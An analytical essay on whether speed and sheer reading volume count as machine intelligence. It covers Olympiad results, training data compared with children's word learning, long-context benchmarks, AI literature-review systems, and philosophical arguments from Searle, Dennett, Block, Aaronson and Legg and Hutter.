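In mathematics, machines have sometimes needed more time than human competitors get. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each, an average of 90 minutes per problem. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal. According to a DeepMind statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, they solved one within minutes but took up to three days on the others. Three days is 48 times the average time a student is allowed per problem.

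A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a version of its Gemini model scored 35 out of 42 points at the Olympiad, a gold-medal result, within the students' time limit. Scientific American reported the same score for an experimental OpenAI system, which worked for two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher, so neither system was superhuman at the contest, even though both ran on hardware that does arithmetic billions of times faster than any contestant.

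The slower systems of 2024 were less capable of competing in the Olympiad, because a student who hands in a solution three days late gets no points for it. They were not necessarily worse at proving theorems. A proof is equally valid however long it took to find, and professional mathematicians often spend months on one. The organisers need a deadline to compare students fairly, whereas the deadline in driving is physical, because a correct decision to brake is useless after the collision.

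Time still matters as evidence of how a program found its proof. With unlimited time, a program could solve any problem that had a proof by checking every possible proof, so its success would be almost no evidence that it could choose promising steps. Three days is far too short for that method, because the number of possible proofs multiplies with every step. AlphaProof must have been highly selective to finish in that time, even if a talented student would have been quicker.

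Two programs given the same amount of time can also use very different amounts of computing. If a search divides neatly among machines, a company with a thousand times as many chips can finish three days of work in under five minutes, even though its program is no better at choosing steps. A fair comparison of the programs would therefore have to limit computing as well, as McCarthy proposed for chess.

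Between 2024 and 2025, the systems came to need less human help as well as less time. In 2024, experts had to translate the problems into a formal language before the systems could start, and then translate the proofs back. Gemini didn't need this help in 2025, because it worked from the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. More chips might have let AlphaProof finish within the time limit instead of taking three days, but it would still have needed the translators.

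## Is reading more than any person could read a capability?

Companies train language models on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. Ordinary software has stored and searched huge archives for decades, so whether this counts as an AI capability depends on what the model does with the text.

### Four things to do with an archive

Suppose a library scans a century of local newspapers. A computer can *store* the articles and *find* each one that contains the word "cholera". A program can also *learn patterns* from them, such as which words tend to follow "outbreak of". A reader can *draw a conclusion* from many articles together. Death notices, complaints about the taste of the water and a report on a new water main might suggest what caused an outbreak, even if no article mentions the cause.

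People call all four of these digesting data. Databases are superhuman at storing and finding data, even without a trained model. Some of their speed comes from good programming. A search program builds an index of the pages on which each word appears, then looks words up there instead of rereading the archive. But few people would call an index AI, so a fast keyword search isn't evidence about AI in particular.

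A fair baseline for an AI system is what conventional search software would achieve on the same machine with the same documents, which rules out differences in chip speed. A chatbot that lists the same cholera articles as the library's search box has added only convenience, but if it correctly works out the cause of the outbreak, everything beyond the list counts as its contribution. Whoever makes the comparison has to specify the search software, because many search engines now use trained networks to match documents by meaning. Plain keyword search is the clearest baseline, since none of its ability comes from training.

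### 88,000 years of reading

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, a person reading without stopping would need about 88,000 years to read 11 trillion words, a plausible amount of training text for a large model.

This figure measures throughput. The company splits the text among thousands of chips, so the figure compares a data centre with one reader. If 88,000 people shared the text, they could finish it in a year, but each would know only the part they had read. Training produces a single set of weights shaped by all of the text, and no group of readers can combine their reading in that way.

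The weights can't hold all the text word for word, though. At about six characters a word, 11 trillion words take up 66 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 0.14 terabytes, less than a four-hundredth as much. Anyone who needs an exact quotation would do better to search a stored copy of the text. The weights store mostly patterns, and the number of words used in training doesn't measure how good those patterns are.

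### Children learn from far less

A large amount of training text can even count against a model. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) reports that children hear at most 30 to 40 million words by the age of three. Eleven trillion is 275,000 times the higher figure. A student who needs a whole library to pass an exam is not a better learner than one who needs a single textbook. The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

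The ratio exaggerates the difference, however. A large model learns chemistry, law and dozens of languages, which no three-year-old knows. Children also see and handle the things people talk about, and adults respond to what they say. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts a child's total at around 100 million words by the age of 13, but for this reason treats its comparison between children and models as only a rough illustration.

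BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, makes the comparison fairer by training models on about as many words as a child hears. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 32 models. Some came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a grammar test, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair than to the incorrect one. On GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, all 32 scored below both Llama and people.

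A model can learn much of English grammar without trillions of words, but understanding seems to take more text, at least with current methods. The small models also failed to learn how to pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, a skill chatbot users take for granted. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the parts of a network needed for this skill appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This is a good argument that volume matters, because here more text seems to produce a new ability and not just more facts.

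The organisers limited how often a model could go over the same text, because entries that repeated it more had done better the year before. Under that limit, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship in the text-only tracks between the number of operations used in training and the final score. The most effective entries changed the network's design or what it was trained to predict, so their advantage came from the program.

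Training on images as well as text has not closed the gap either. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) notes that the only 2025 entry trained on both did not beat the organisers' baseline models. A single entry is weak evidence about whether sight helps children learn language. *Baby Scale* (2026) gives a more direct reason to think that something is missing from text. It describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. These models improved acceptably on grammar with more data, but did less well on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text.

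Frank's own study suggests that children also get better at learning. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of listening were equally useful, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. His estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling the age multiplies the odds by more than 1,500.

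When Frank trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ stayed close to 1. The measures are not quite the same, because he tracked how well the models predicted a word but whether the children said it. Children's brains also mature as they listen, so κ combines the effects of better learning methods and brain development. But the difference is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that computing speed makes up for the program's inefficient learning. A company can train such a program only because its computers get through trillions of words in a reasonable time.

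### Finding Dresden in a long book

A trained model also has to use the text it receives with a question, which researchers call its *context*. By late 2026, several leading models accepted up to a million tokens, the length of several novels. Researchers usually test whether models can use this much text by hiding one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant "haystack" and asking about it.

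Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the question and the needle often share words, so a model can succeed by matching them, as keyword search would. Their test, *NoLiMa*, removes the shared words. For example, the needle may be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question may be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden.

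Almost all of the 13 models could do this in short texts. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored at most half of what they had in short texts. GPT-4o, one of the exceptions, fell from 99.3 percent to 69.7 percent. When Modarressi and colleagues used questions that shared words with the needle, accuracy stayed at about 98 percent even in long texts.

A keyword search for "Dresden" would return nothing, however fast the computer. If keyword search is the fair baseline, a model deserves credit for each answer it gets right without matching words, but very little for scoring 98 percent when the words match. Models get fewer answers right without matching words as the text gets longer. A model that accepts a million tokens may be able to search all of them for a name and still miss an obvious connection in a short book.

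Newer models show the same weakness. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses between fixed options. All three became less accurate beyond 16,000 tokens. Jev's accuracy was 93.5 percent on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but 74.5 percent at around 20,000. All three also did worst when the evidence was near the middle of the text. Databases don't have this problem, because an index makes a word on page 500 as easy to find as one on page 1.

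Irrelevant text can also interfere with reasoning that doesn't depend on it. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), four models scored 9 to 15 percent lower on olympiad mathematics when the problem came with extra material. Their written reasoning on the same problems was also shorter, by up to 74 percent on average. This may explain some of the lost accuracy, since models calculate better when they write out more steps. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from their context, found that extra reasoning often made little difference when the context was under 4,000 tokens but helped more models as it grew. Faster hardware can therefore recover part of the loss by making longer reasoning practical.

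Changing the program can also recover some of the lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 36.7 percent on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2 percent at 32,000. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusted how the model handles word positions depending on the question, which raised these scores to 56.5 and 29.1 percent. The model still did worse at the longer length.

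### Evidence in many places

NoLiMa asks for one sentence, whereas the cause of the cholera outbreak was spread over many articles. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, studied this harder kind of question with 6,550 examples, in texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They measured three things besides length:

- *Scope* is the share of the text that is evidence. If 600 tokens out of 100,000 matter, the scope is 0.6 percent.
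- *Dispersion* is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. It is 0 if the evidence is all in one block and 1 if it stretches from the first token to the last.
- *Depth* is the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. To decide which of two films came out first, a model looks up both dates and then compares them. The depth is 2, because neither lookup has to wait for the other.

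Across four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores were lower when any of the three was higher. Qin and colleagues conclude that performance falls sharply with length when the evidence is dispersed, but the effects they measured are much smaller than that suggests. Within the same kind of task, the predicted score was 2.0 percentage points lower for a fairly long text than for a fairly short one when the evidence was widely spread, and 1.1 points lower when it was close together. However, the study could have missed losses at shorter lengths, because its shortest texts had 32,000 tokens, the length at which most models had already lost half their score on NoLiMa.

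If long texts are difficult, a system might do better by reading less. *UNREAL* (2026) used one model both to select relevant passages and to answer from them. On one set of tasks, selected passages always gave better results than the full text. Researchers disagree about why. The title of *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which extends NoLiMa to a million characters and requires models to cite their evidence, attributes the difficulty to finding the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models do worse with long texts even when they find everything they need. Both could be true of different tasks. Either way, the amount of text a model accepts is a poor guide to how much of it the model can use.

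None of this shows that models are worse than people at long texts. At 1.3 tokens per word, 32,000 tokens is about 25,000 words, so an average reader would need an hour and three-quarters to read the haystack and might well have forgotten Yuki by the end. People also lose accuracy when they hurry. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) gave 39 people 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text. They read 192 words a minute when they had 30 seconds and 166 when they had 90, but at the faster speed they skipped more words and understood less. A model would easily beat a person if both had one minute for the haystack, but the result is much harder to predict if the person has all day and can take notes.

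### Reviewing the research literature

Scientists have to draw conclusions from more papers than they can read, so several groups have compared AI systems with experts at this task. The systems may have an advantage in *coverage* (including evidence that people leave out), *speed*, or *judgement* (drawing better conclusions from the same evidence).

An early claim that AI had surpassed people came from *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), which describes PaperQA2, a system that uses a language model to search for papers and write answers that cite them. One of its uses was to find claims that other papers contradict. The people who checked these contradictions received a claim and some passages, and were told to compare them without judging whether either was true. A careful reader could make any one of these comparisons, so the system's advantage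 was mainly that it could check a claim against far more papers than a person has time for. The test did not include deciding which paper was right, which would have taken more judgement.

OpenScholar, a later system, searches a large collection of papers, drafts an answer and then revises it using its own feedback. *OpenScholar* (2024) compared the system's answers with 108 written by experts. Judges preferred the answers from OpenScholar's own small model to the experts' 51 percent of the time. They preferred GPT-4o's answers 70 percent of the time when it worked within the OpenScholar system, but only 31 percent when it had no access to the papers. The trained model was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the search and revision steps.

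The judges' more detailed ratings also favoured the system mainly for its coverage and organisation. Conventional search software could supply part of that coverage but couldn't write the answers. Measuring how much the trained parts of the search contributed would require giving GPT-4o an ordinary keyword search of the same papers.

The comparison group matters here as well. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that PhD students wrote the human answers and that the judges were PhDs and postdocs. The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that there were 16 judges. Beating PhD students is an achievement, but it doesn't show that a system is better than every person, including a professor who has followed the topic for thirty years.

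### 1,500 papers in 12 hours

Edison Scientific's Kosmos works on a much larger scale. Given a dataset and a research goal, it alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report that the system reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run.

They asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports, without showing them the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists could support 79.4 percent of the statements. The results varied with the type of statement:

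| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
| --- | --- |
| Based on data analysis | 85.5 percent |
| Based on the literature | 82.1 percent |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9 percent |

The synthesis statements come closest to drawing a conclusion from many sources, and more than two in five were wrong. The sample is small, since the percentages correspond to 11 correct statements out of 19. Nobody gave human scientists the same test, so their error rate on statements this ambitious is unknown. But a reader who knew only the figure of 1,500 papers would probably expect fewer errors.

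Mitchener and colleagues estimate that a run does about 4.1 months of expert work. They calculated this from assumed rather than measured times of 15 minutes for an expert to read a paper and two hours for each data analysis. Reading the 1,500 papers accounts for 375 hours, more than half of the total. At 238 words a minute, a person reads about 3,600 words in 15 minutes, which is less than most full papers, so the estimate may be too low for someone who reads every word. But it may be far too high for the work the question needed. An expert who already knows the field might read 40 well-chosen papers and ignore the other 1,460, and by this calculation the expert's better selection would count as less work.

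The scientists who collaborated on the runs gave a different estimate, that the findings would have taken them an average of 6.1 months. This is a better measure because it is based on the results rather than the amount of reading, though it still depends on the memories and guesses of seven groups. Kosmos's speed advantage is probably large even if both estimates are several times too high, but the accuracy figures don't suggest that it has better judgement.

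### Twelve work-years in two days

The best evidence of an advantage beyond speed comes from medicine. A *systematic review* tries to find every study on a question, such as whether a drug works. Reviewers begin with a broad keyword search, which can return thousands of papers. Conventional software runs this search, but the difficult work comes afterward, when reviewers read the abstracts to decide which studies qualify.

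*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes how researchers used a system called otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The system processed 146,276 search results in two days, an average of about 50 a minute. The researchers estimated, without timing a comparison, that the same work would take one person around 12 years.

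They also compared otto-SR with the usual method, in which two people work on each review. In screening, otto-SR correctly kept 96.7 percent of the studies that qualified, while people kept 81.7 percent. It also rejected unsuitable papers almost as reliably as people did, at 97.9 percent compared with 98.1, so it wasn't simply keeping nearly everything. When copying out the studies' data, otto-SR was correct 93.1 percent of the time, compared with 79.7 percent for people.

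Keyword search can't explain these scores because both sides started from the same kind of search results, and speed can't explain them directly because they measure accuracy. Deciding whether a study qualifies takes some judgement. But the human reviewers may have known what qualified and missed studies because they were tired after hundreds of abstracts. If so, otto-SR's advantage was that its accuracy doesn't drop with fatigue, which is also true of a calculator. Giving reviewers a few dozen of the abstracts they got wrong, with plenty of time for each, would show whether their mistakes came from poor judgement or fatigue.

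## Would a mind be less intelligent if it ran slowly?

A program gives the same answers on a slow chip as on a fast one, as long as nothing in it depends on a clock. If the Gemini system that reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad had run a million times more slowly, it would have needed about 500 years for each session of four and a half hours, but it would have written the same proofs, worth the same 35 points. If intelligence lies in the program, the slow system is just as intelligent as the fast one.

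Philosophers have argued about slow minds mostly to decide whether a machine thinks at all. Psychologists who study mental speed want to know why some people score higher than others on intelligence tests. These two questions could have different answers, because a very slow machine might think and still be much less capable than a fast one.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's best-known thought experiment involves a very slow computer. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which he can't read, and a rule book in English for matching them by shape. People outside hand in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to hand back answers that they can't tell from a native speaker's. He might be asked his favourite colour and answer blue without understanding the question or his answer. He does what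 a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole room understands Chinese. He answers that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole room, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

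Searle used the Chinese room to attack the view that anything running the right program has a mind, even a computer made of beer cans and powered by windmills. Someone who holds that view can't reject the room for being extremely slow, because it runs the same program as a fast machine would. Searle doesn't think speed would help either, since shuffling the symbols faster would not teach him what they mean.

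### A magnet in a dark room

In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland reply to Searle by imagining a sceptic who tests this suggestion by waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet produces electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark, so the sceptic decides that the theory is wrong. The magnet does produce waves, but it moves too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so the waves are too long and too weak for the eye to detect.

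The Churchlands use this to argue that Searle, like the sceptic, has mistaken a failure of imagination for a proof. They aren't arguing that speed matters, though it looks that way. They agree with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and deny only that he has shown that no program could.

The Churchlands also accept that a slow system could think. Searle had described a gym full of people acting as the parts of a neural network. The Churchlands calculate that a brain-sized network would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If somebody did assemble it, they say, we should assume by default that this "large, slow, oddly made" brain would think.

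Searle replied that light has physical effects, while a symbol has no power except to cause the next step in a program. He argued that he could read the symbols in the room as chess moves and an onlooker could read them as stock market predictions, so nothing makes them Chinese thoughts in particular. If this objection is good, it applies however fast the program runs.

Another reason the comparison with light is weak evidence about speed is that moving the magnet faster produces a different wave, which can do things the slow wave can't, such as trigger the cells of the eye. Running a program faster just produces the same steps and answers sooner.

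### Keeping up with the world

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks an answer that comes too late can be as bad as no answer. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) compares two machines that run the same program, one about a million times more slowly than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. If the fast machine takes a quarter of a second to brake, the slow one takes almost three days. Dennett thinks we may therefore call the fast machine "literally a mind" and refuse to call the slow one a mind.

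Dennett thinks speed matters relative to events, and he doesn't believe that anything mysterious happens above a certain speed. If everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, but in our world a mind that slow would be "worse than moronic". He compares anyone who ignores this to a supporter of President Reagan's missile-defence plan who insists that the right program could be written, though it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile.

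Dennett is clearly right about capabilities, at least as people measure them in practice, since the slow machine can't drive a car or return a serve. But it can still prove theorems, and it is odd to deny that a machine that proves theorems has a mind just because it can't drive.

His test has another strange consequence. Dennett remarks that slowing down the outside world would have the same effect as speeding up the machine, "if that made sense". It does make sense for a program running in a simulation, such as a video game. Suppose the slow machine controls a character in a game, and the game's owner slows the game by a factor of a million too. The machine can now keep up with the game, so by Dennett's test it has become a mind, although nothing inside it has changed. That is hard to accept unless having a mind or being intelligent is a relation between a system and its surroundings, rather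 than something the system has on its own.

Dennett also suspected that no electronic computer could run the right program fast enough to match a person. He cited an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) puts the Fugaku supercomputer's speed in 2020 at 415 times the brain estimate. Dennett warned that the estimate would be far too low if molecules inside each neuron also do some of the computing, so this comparison doesn't refute him. But a lack of speed is a less plausible obstacle than it was in 1987.

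Raw speed was also a poor guide to how fast a machine could do a task. The Churchlands pointed out that signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain, yet computers of the 1980s took far longer than an animal to recognise an object. They blamed the machines' design, which worked one step at a time, while a brain handles millions of signals at once.

### A machine that looks up every reply

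A fast machine might converse well without thinking. The philosopher Ned Block designed an imaginary machine to show this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He supposes that a large team of programmers lists every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are always sensible. The programmers might base those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. The judge responds, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth.

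This machine would pass any Turing test of up to an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers thought of all its clever remarks before the test began. With a good index it could also reply almost instantly, because it never has to work anything out.

People save time in the same way on a small scale. Šekrst and Skansi describe a child multiplying 771 by 81, who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 but has to work out the rest. If she had memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers, she would answer at once without multiplying, so a quick answer may be evidence of less thinking.

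The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful English sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The list of conversations grows exponentially with their length, because each extra sentence multiplies the list by 10¹⁵, and the machine's memory would have to grow by the same factor.

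Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That seems right. But his machine gives us little reason to doubt that a real system that converses well for an hour is intelligent. The real system can't contain the list, so it must produce its replies in some other way.

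Dennett suggested repairing the definition by requiring the machine to avoid an exponential explosion in how much it searches. Block replied that this concedes his main point, because the definition now depends on what happens inside the machine and not just on its output. He also replied that human brains may not avoid the explosion either, but only postpone it long enough to get through a human conversation. If postponing it is enough, a table that used some memory-saving tricks might qualify too. The first reply is convincing, but the second depends on tricks that Block only sketches, such as limiting the conversation to a vocabulary of 850 words and letting the machine ramble as bored people do.

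### Why growth matters more than seconds

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a problem requires, which is how it separates a large table from an impossible one. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) thinks philosophers should care whether a computer takes 10 seconds or so long that no computer could ever finish, even if they may not care whether it takes 10 seconds or 20. He compares the larger gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

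Complexity theorists study how the number of steps a method takes grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Growth is *polynomial* if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of *n*. Long multiplication, for example, takes about *n*² steps for two *n*-digit numbers. Growth is *exponential* if each increase in *n* multiplies the number of steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps, for example, takes twice as many each time *n* goes up by one.

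Suppose a computer can perform a trillion steps before a deadline. A method that takes *n*² steps can handle problems up to size one million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps can only reach size 39. On a computer a million times faster, the first limit rises to one billion and the second to 59. Replacing the 2ⁿ method with the *n*² method would raise the limit far more than the faster computer does, on either machine.

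Aaronson argues that small differences in running time depend too much on the details of technology to have much philosophical interest. The gap between polynomial and exponential growth stays the same on almost any machine. The program-only view therefore has a principled reason to credit a program for how its work grows with the size of the input, which depends on the method, but not for a constant speed-up, which comes from the chip.

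The distinction also affects the Chinese room. Šekrst and Skansi endorse an objection by the computer scientist Ian Parberry, who complained that Searle had imagined a world in which computation uses no resources. If the rule book is a table of stored replies, it grows exponentially and no human could use it. But Searle never says that it is a table, and it could be a compact program like a language model. If he worked through the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier by hand, at one operation a second, he would need over 4,000 years for each token. That is hopelessly slow, but the number is far smaller than 10¹⁵⁰⁰, and a fast chip does the same steps in a fraction of a second. Parberry's objection therefore rules out a room that uses a table, but not one that runs a compact program slowly.

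Aaronson describes a related reply to Searle. On this view, people are right that a giant table understands nothing, but such a table couldn't exist. A program small enough to exist would have to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason, because otherwise nobody could explain how so little code produced so many sensible replies. Aaronson finds this argument "extremely interesting" but won't commit to it, since it implies that a difference in efficiency could make one machine conscious and another not, even if their replies were identical.

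His caution about consciousness seems wise, but the reply is more persuasive about ability. A student who can solve any equation of a certain kind with one page of notes probably understands something that a student with a million worked answers does not.

Even so, intelligence can't depend only on how quickly the required computation grows. Aaronson admits that an exponential method can beat a polynomial one in practice if the exponential growth is slow enough, and real conversations never get long enough for the theory to apply strictly. Block describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so the work doesn't grow exponentially, but he thinks the computer would be doing physics and not thinking. Many people would disagree, and he acknowledges that his argument is incomplete. Šekrst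 and Skansi take a middle position, arguing that efficiency is necessary for consciousness on some problems but not sufficient, since an ordinary computer multiplies ten-digit numbers easily. They also deny that slow computation shows a lack of consciousness.

### Quick people and test scores

Among people, speed and intelligence tend to go together. *Processing Speed and Executive Attention as Causes of Intelligence* (Mashburn, Barnett and Engle, 2023) reviews more than a century of research on the connection. An 1894 study of over 1,100 children found that those whom teachers rated as bright reacted faster than those rated average or dull. In 1901 Clark Wissler found no link between simple mental tests and grades among students at Columbia University, though the students were probably too similar in ability for a link to show up.

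Later researchers used harder tasks. In 1964 a psychologist named Roth asked 58 people to press a button next to whichever light came on. People take longer to respond when there are more lights, and their reaction time grows by about the same amount each time the number of lights doubles. Roth found that intelligence scores had no correlation with overall reaction time, but had a correlation of −0.39 with how much a person slowed down at each doubling. People who slowed down less tended to score higher.

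More recent results conflict. In a 2019 study by Gidon Frischkorn and colleagues, reaction times had correlations of −0.46 to −0.55 with intelligence and working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. In a 2002 study by Andrew Conway and colleagues, working memory reliably predicted intelligence, but speed did not. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is 15 percent for −0.39 and 30 percent for −0.55, so even the strongest of these results leaves most of the differences between people unexplained by speed.

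The correlation may not be due to speed itself either. Some intelligence tests have a time limit, so quick people can score higher just by reaching more of the questions. Mashburn and colleagues think attention is more fundamental than speed, and that fast reactions are mostly a sign of good attention. Someone whose mind wanders will sometimes miss a light coming on, and will also lose track of a difficult problem.

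### Faster on nicotine

A better way to test whether speed makes people more intelligent is to speed them up. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) did this in *Faster, but not smarter* by giving people nicotine through the skin. According to *Faster equals smarter?*, their conference abstract about the experiment, 47 people took part, and the researchers compared each person's results on nicotine with their results on a placebo. The study was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the people testing them knew when a participant was on nicotine.

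Schubert and colleagues measured speed with a task in which people memorise a short list and then decide whether a given item was on it. Nicotine shortened people's reaction times. It also shortened the delay before the P3, an electrical response in the brain that psychologists associate with higher-level thinking. But it had no statistically significant effect on their intelligence scores. The researchers concluded that greater speed does not cause greater intelligence, and that some feature of the brain's structure may produce both.

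The experiment is more informative than another correlation would be, but "no effect" is too strong a conclusion. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. For the intelligence scores, the figure was 7.8 percent, not far above that cutoff. Nicotine accounted for an estimated 5 percent of the variation in those scores, compared with 8 percent for reaction times. The abstract doesn't give the direction of the change in intelligence scores, and a larger study could easily find a small effect either way.

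Nicotine also does more than change the brain's speed. *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* describes an experiment in which nicotine helped the people who had performed worst without it and impaired those who had performed best. If something similar happened here, harm to something else could have hidden a benefit from faster processing. The study is decent evidence against the idea that a slightly faster brain is a much more intelligent one, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

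### Changing the clock

The same experiment is easy with a computer, because an engineer can halve a chip's clock speed and change nothing else. The model's score on an untimed test stays the same.

Nobody can move a brain to faster hardware. A person who reacts quickly may also have better attention or a better-connected brain, so it is reasonable to treat quickness as weak evidence of intelligence in people. A model that moves to a faster chip gets quicker without gaining any of the advantages that usually accompany quickness. Šekrst and Skansi expect that we would be more tempted to see intelligence in a fast answer from thousands of computers than in a brilliant answer that took much longer. Judging intelligence by speed works badly with machines, even if it may work tolerably well with people.

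Slowing down may also impair a brain in a way that it doesn't impair a computer. Some psychologists believe that slow processing weakens other mental abilities. Forgetting could be one cause. A person who works slowly through a long sum may lose the first partial result before reaching the last, because memories fade at the same rate however fast the person calculates. A computer keeps a stored number until the program replaces it, and slowing its clock delays every step equally, so each result is still there when the program needs it.

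Faster AI models may tend to be less capable. A larger model is usually better but slower on the same chip, and writing out the steps improves a model's arithmetic but delays its answer.

A faster chip raises a program's scores when the program uses the saved time to compute more, as most chess programs do. But the program would choose the same move on a slower chip if it had time to examine as many positions.

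## How do definitions and tests of machine intelligence count speed?

Anyone who defines intelligence precisely has to decide whether the same program scores higher on a faster chip. Under the best-known mathematical definition, it doesn't, because the formula has no term for time. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, bases its formula on the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses that ability as a single number.

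### A score without a clock

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is whatever responds to them, such as a game of chess. The two take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

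- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
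- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose only two environments existed, one with a complexity of 3 bits and one with 5. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second would score 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights could change which of two agents ranks higher, but they could not make the formula sensitive to speed, because the expected reward doesn't depend on how long the agent takes.

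Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence doesn't depend on time because the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. They illustrate their framework with a game in which a player must guess how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, before the coins settle. The formal version has no such deadline. The result follows the guess, whether the agent took a second or a century. Two machines that run the same program at different speeds are therefore the same agent and have the same score.

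AIXI gets the highest possible score, which makes it the most intelligent agent under this definition. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in, and everything that might happen there, before each action. No computer could run it, because a machine that followed its rule exactly would never finish choosing its first action.

Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, but it gets a very low score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Chess is a single environment with a small weight in the score, and Deep Blue could do nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of its past actions and the rewards that followed.

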